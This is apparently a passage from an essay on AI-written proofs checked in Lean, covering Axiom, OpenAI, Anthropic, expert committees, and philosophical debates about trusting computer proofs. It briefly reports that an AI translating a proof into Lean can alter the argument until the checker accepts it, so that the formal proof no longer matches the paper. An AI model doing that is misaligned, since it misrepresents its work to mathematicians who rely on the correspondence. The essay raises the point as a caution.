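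Such mistakes can go unnoticed in a much longer statement. The company Axiom used AI agents to produce a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the original proof fills about 15,000 pages and the formal one about 43.1 million lines. Buzzard counted roughly 5,600 lines of definitions that a reader would have to check to be sure what the theorem states, and had not met anyone who had carefully checked the hardest ones.

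Buzzard thinks the best evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom proved it. A random mistake in a definition would often make the theorem false, and then no proof would exist. That check catches statements that are too strong but not those that are too weak, which are easier to prove than the intended theorem. For example, proving that some number above 100 has no divisor from 2 to 10 doesn't prove that a prime above 100 exists, because 121 (11 × 11) also fits the description.

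The outside experts found this kind of weakness in OpenAI's proof about Yang–Mills theory. 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026) dates the theory to 1954. Physicists use it to describe the carriers of the strong nuclear force, but nobody had proved that its quantum version is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. OpenAI announced an AI-written proof in October 2026 and gave its material to a committee of five experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross.

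The committee relied on the computer to check that the steps were valid. Douglas and colleagues reported on 3 November that they were comparing the definitions and problem statements in Lean with the standard ones. One member, Arthur Jaffe, was particularly well placed to do this because he and Witten had written the official description of the problem, *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*.

In their statement of 25 November, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote that the theorem OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak". It didn't establish that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee formulated stronger tests, and the proof passed them. The result was right, but a layperson could not have noticed that the first theorem failed to show it.

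In late November, the community that maintains Lean had an easier task with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof, written with Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean. Buzzard's post had listed four questions to ask about any such proof, and Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers them:

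| Question | Evidence for the Riemann proof |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement correct? | Experts had already vetted it as part of Mathlib, Lean's main library |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same output |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two independent tools confirmed an exact match |
| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel and several other checkers accepted it |

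KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) points out that the statement was already in the library, so Alpöge couldn't have worded it to suit the proof. Where possible, someone other than the prover should write the statement.

A paper described as "checked in Lean" may have a main theorem that wasn't checked. In October, OpenAI released a collection of 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Buzzard reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper had Lean code could easily have assumed so.

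### What else the experts contributed

A formal statement can also be correct while the accompanying paper is wrong. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) examined OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and found that the Lean proof didn't correspond to the written one. An AI translating a written argument into Lean can change the argument until the kernel accepts it, so the check doesn't guarantee that the original argument works.

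Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program can resolve the ambiguities in every mathematical text. Experts can still settle the meaning of a particular statement, as the Yang–Mills committee did. Someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true needs a correct statement and a valid formal proof, even if the paper contains errors. A student who wants to learn the argument from the paper needs it to match the formal proof.

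The committee also looked at where the ideas came from and concluded that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction. A kernel can't detect this, because credits don't affect whether a proof is valid. Missing credits are unfair to the people who did the earlier work, and they make a proof harder to understand because readers don't know where to find the ideas explained.

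Fortnow explains why VP ≠ VNP does not settle P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic version of P ≠ NP. The theorem covers only calculations built from additions and multiplications, which could be much weaker than ordinary computer programs. Fortnow concludes that P versus NP remains far out of reach, though someone who read only the headlines might think it was nearly settled.

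Explaining why a theorem is true takes longer than checking its proof by machine. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, the quantum information researcher Yuen presumes that OpenAI's proof of a problem he had worked on is correct, partly because it has a Lean version, but expects to need time to digest it. In Aaronson (2026), *The Mathocalypse*, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz says the written proof of another long-standing conjecture is impossible to read without AI help. For the Riemann proof, Alpöge published only the code and a four-page note, according to Maier (2026), *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*.

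### How far "anyone" extends

Anyone can run a proof checker in principle, but a large proof can require a powerful computer. Buzzard ran out of memory when compiling Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and succeeded only after the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Checking can be much faster than compiling. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the checker nanoda checked the full exported proof in less than 28 minutes.

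People also need access to the proof. The Yang–Mills committee withheld OpenAI's material during its review, so other mathematicians had to take the committee's word. *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026) describes the pressure to publish and reports that the committee planned to release the Lean version first and the 1,147 written pages later. The Lean proof came out on 10 November, according to *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI* (Lausson, 2026).

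Most people will never run Lean or read a formal statement. They rely on others who have, as pilots rely on the people who tested TCAS. But anyone, including strangers and rivals, can look for a fault in a published proof without permission and show everybody else what they find. Their reports are more independent than the opinions of a guru's followers, at least if they use different checkers. Mathematicians could wait for these reports, unlike someone deciding whether to follow a robot through smoke. Once the proof has been checked, a newcomer can use the theorem immediately.

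### Accepting what nobody understands

The four-colour proof started a philosophical dispute that the AI-written proofs have made more pressing. Thomas Tymoczko (1979) argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* that mathematicians must be able to survey a proof, meaning read it through and see that it works. Nobody could do that with the computer's part of this proof. Tymoczko concluded that accepting the theorem means relying partly on an experiment, so mathematics had become more like the natural sciences.

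Tymoczko imagined a community of Martians with a brilliant mathematician called Simon. Simon proves many theorems that others can check, then announces results whose proofs are too long for them to check. The Martians accept these results because Simon says so. Tymoczko thought that an appeal to a computer had much the same form as an appeal to Simon.

Paul Teller (1980) replied in *Computer Proof* that being able to survey a proof helps people check it but isn't part of what makes it a proof, so using computers to check proofs doesn't change the idea of proof. Formal proofs strengthen this reply, because the Martians could judge Simon only by past successes, while Lean users can have several programs examine the proof itself. Still, no person surveys 17 million lines, and Tymoczko was right that confidence in the result depends on physical machines having worked properly.

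Computer proofs are not necessarily less certain than human ones. Long human proofs also depend on fallible memories and on referees who may miss errors. Appel and Haken made mistakes in the part of their proof they did by hand. Three papers in OpenAI's October collection have since been retracted because of a sign error, and none of them had a Lean proof.

In *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998), Tyler Burge objects to Tymoczko's view that knowledge gained from a computer proof must be empirical. He argues that people are entitled to accept a message they understand from an apparently rational source unless they have a reason to doubt it. On this view, someone who learns a theorem from a computer doesn't first need evidence that the computer is reliable. They need experience to receive the message, but that experience isn't what justifies believing it.

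That entitlement gives users of a language model little protection. A chatbot's invented answer about a film is as easy to understand as a correct one, and anyone who has heard that chatbots invent answers already has a reason for doubt. In *Epistemic Entitlements and the Practice of Computer Simulation*, John Symons and Ramón Alvarado (2019) criticise applying Burge's argument to computer simulations. They argue that science has stricter standards than everyday conversation, so scientists need empirical evidence, good engineering and established theory before they trust a simulation.

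In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), Juan Durán and Nico Formanek accept that nobody can follow every step of a large simulation. They propose basing trust on the reliability of the process instead of its transparency, and suggest four kinds of evidence for it: tests of the program and its model, agreement between different models, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. A person can then be justified in believing a result without understanding how the computer reached it.

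A program's record of reliability may not apply to all of its results. Lean's kernel had an excellent record on proofs that people wrote in good faith, but that was little evidence that it would reject a proof built to exploit a bug. Knowing a program's average reliability also doesn't let users identify which results are wrong. A certificate removes this second problem for the program that found the answer, because only the checker has to be reliable. Even if Claude failed at most of the theorems it attempted, people would still have good reason to accept the proofs that passed the checker.

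People can therefore be justified in believing that VP ≠ VNP, and in using the theorem, without understanding the proof. They would need to understand it to see why the permanent is so hard to compute, or whether the same idea could help with P versus NP.

### Where certificates run out

Even in mathematics, a short certificate may not exist. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* gives the example of breaking a large number into its prime factors, which is hard to do but easy to check by multiplying the factors together. A planner can easily confirm that a delivery route is 105 kilometres long, but nobody knows whether there is always a short proof that no shorter route exists. The numbers assigned to the stops may give a bound well below the length of the best route, leaving the planner unsure how much shorter the route could be.

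Outside mathematics, the main obstacle is that the answer depends on facts the program doesn't have. A chatbot can't print a calculation that proves a sudden headache isn't caused by bleeding in the brain. A brain scan could help settle it, but that is a new measurement, which the chatbot can't supply. A forecast of a 70% chance of rain is harder still to confirm, because the next day's weather can't prove it right or wrong. Only a long series of such forecasts can show whether it rains on about 70% of those days.

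For advice, someone could write down assumptions and have a computer prove what follows from them. The hotel manager might receive a formal proof that including breakfast earns more, provided that 60% of guests want it and will pay 10 euros extra. The kernel would confirm the reasoning, but the manager would still have to find out whether the guests want breakfast.
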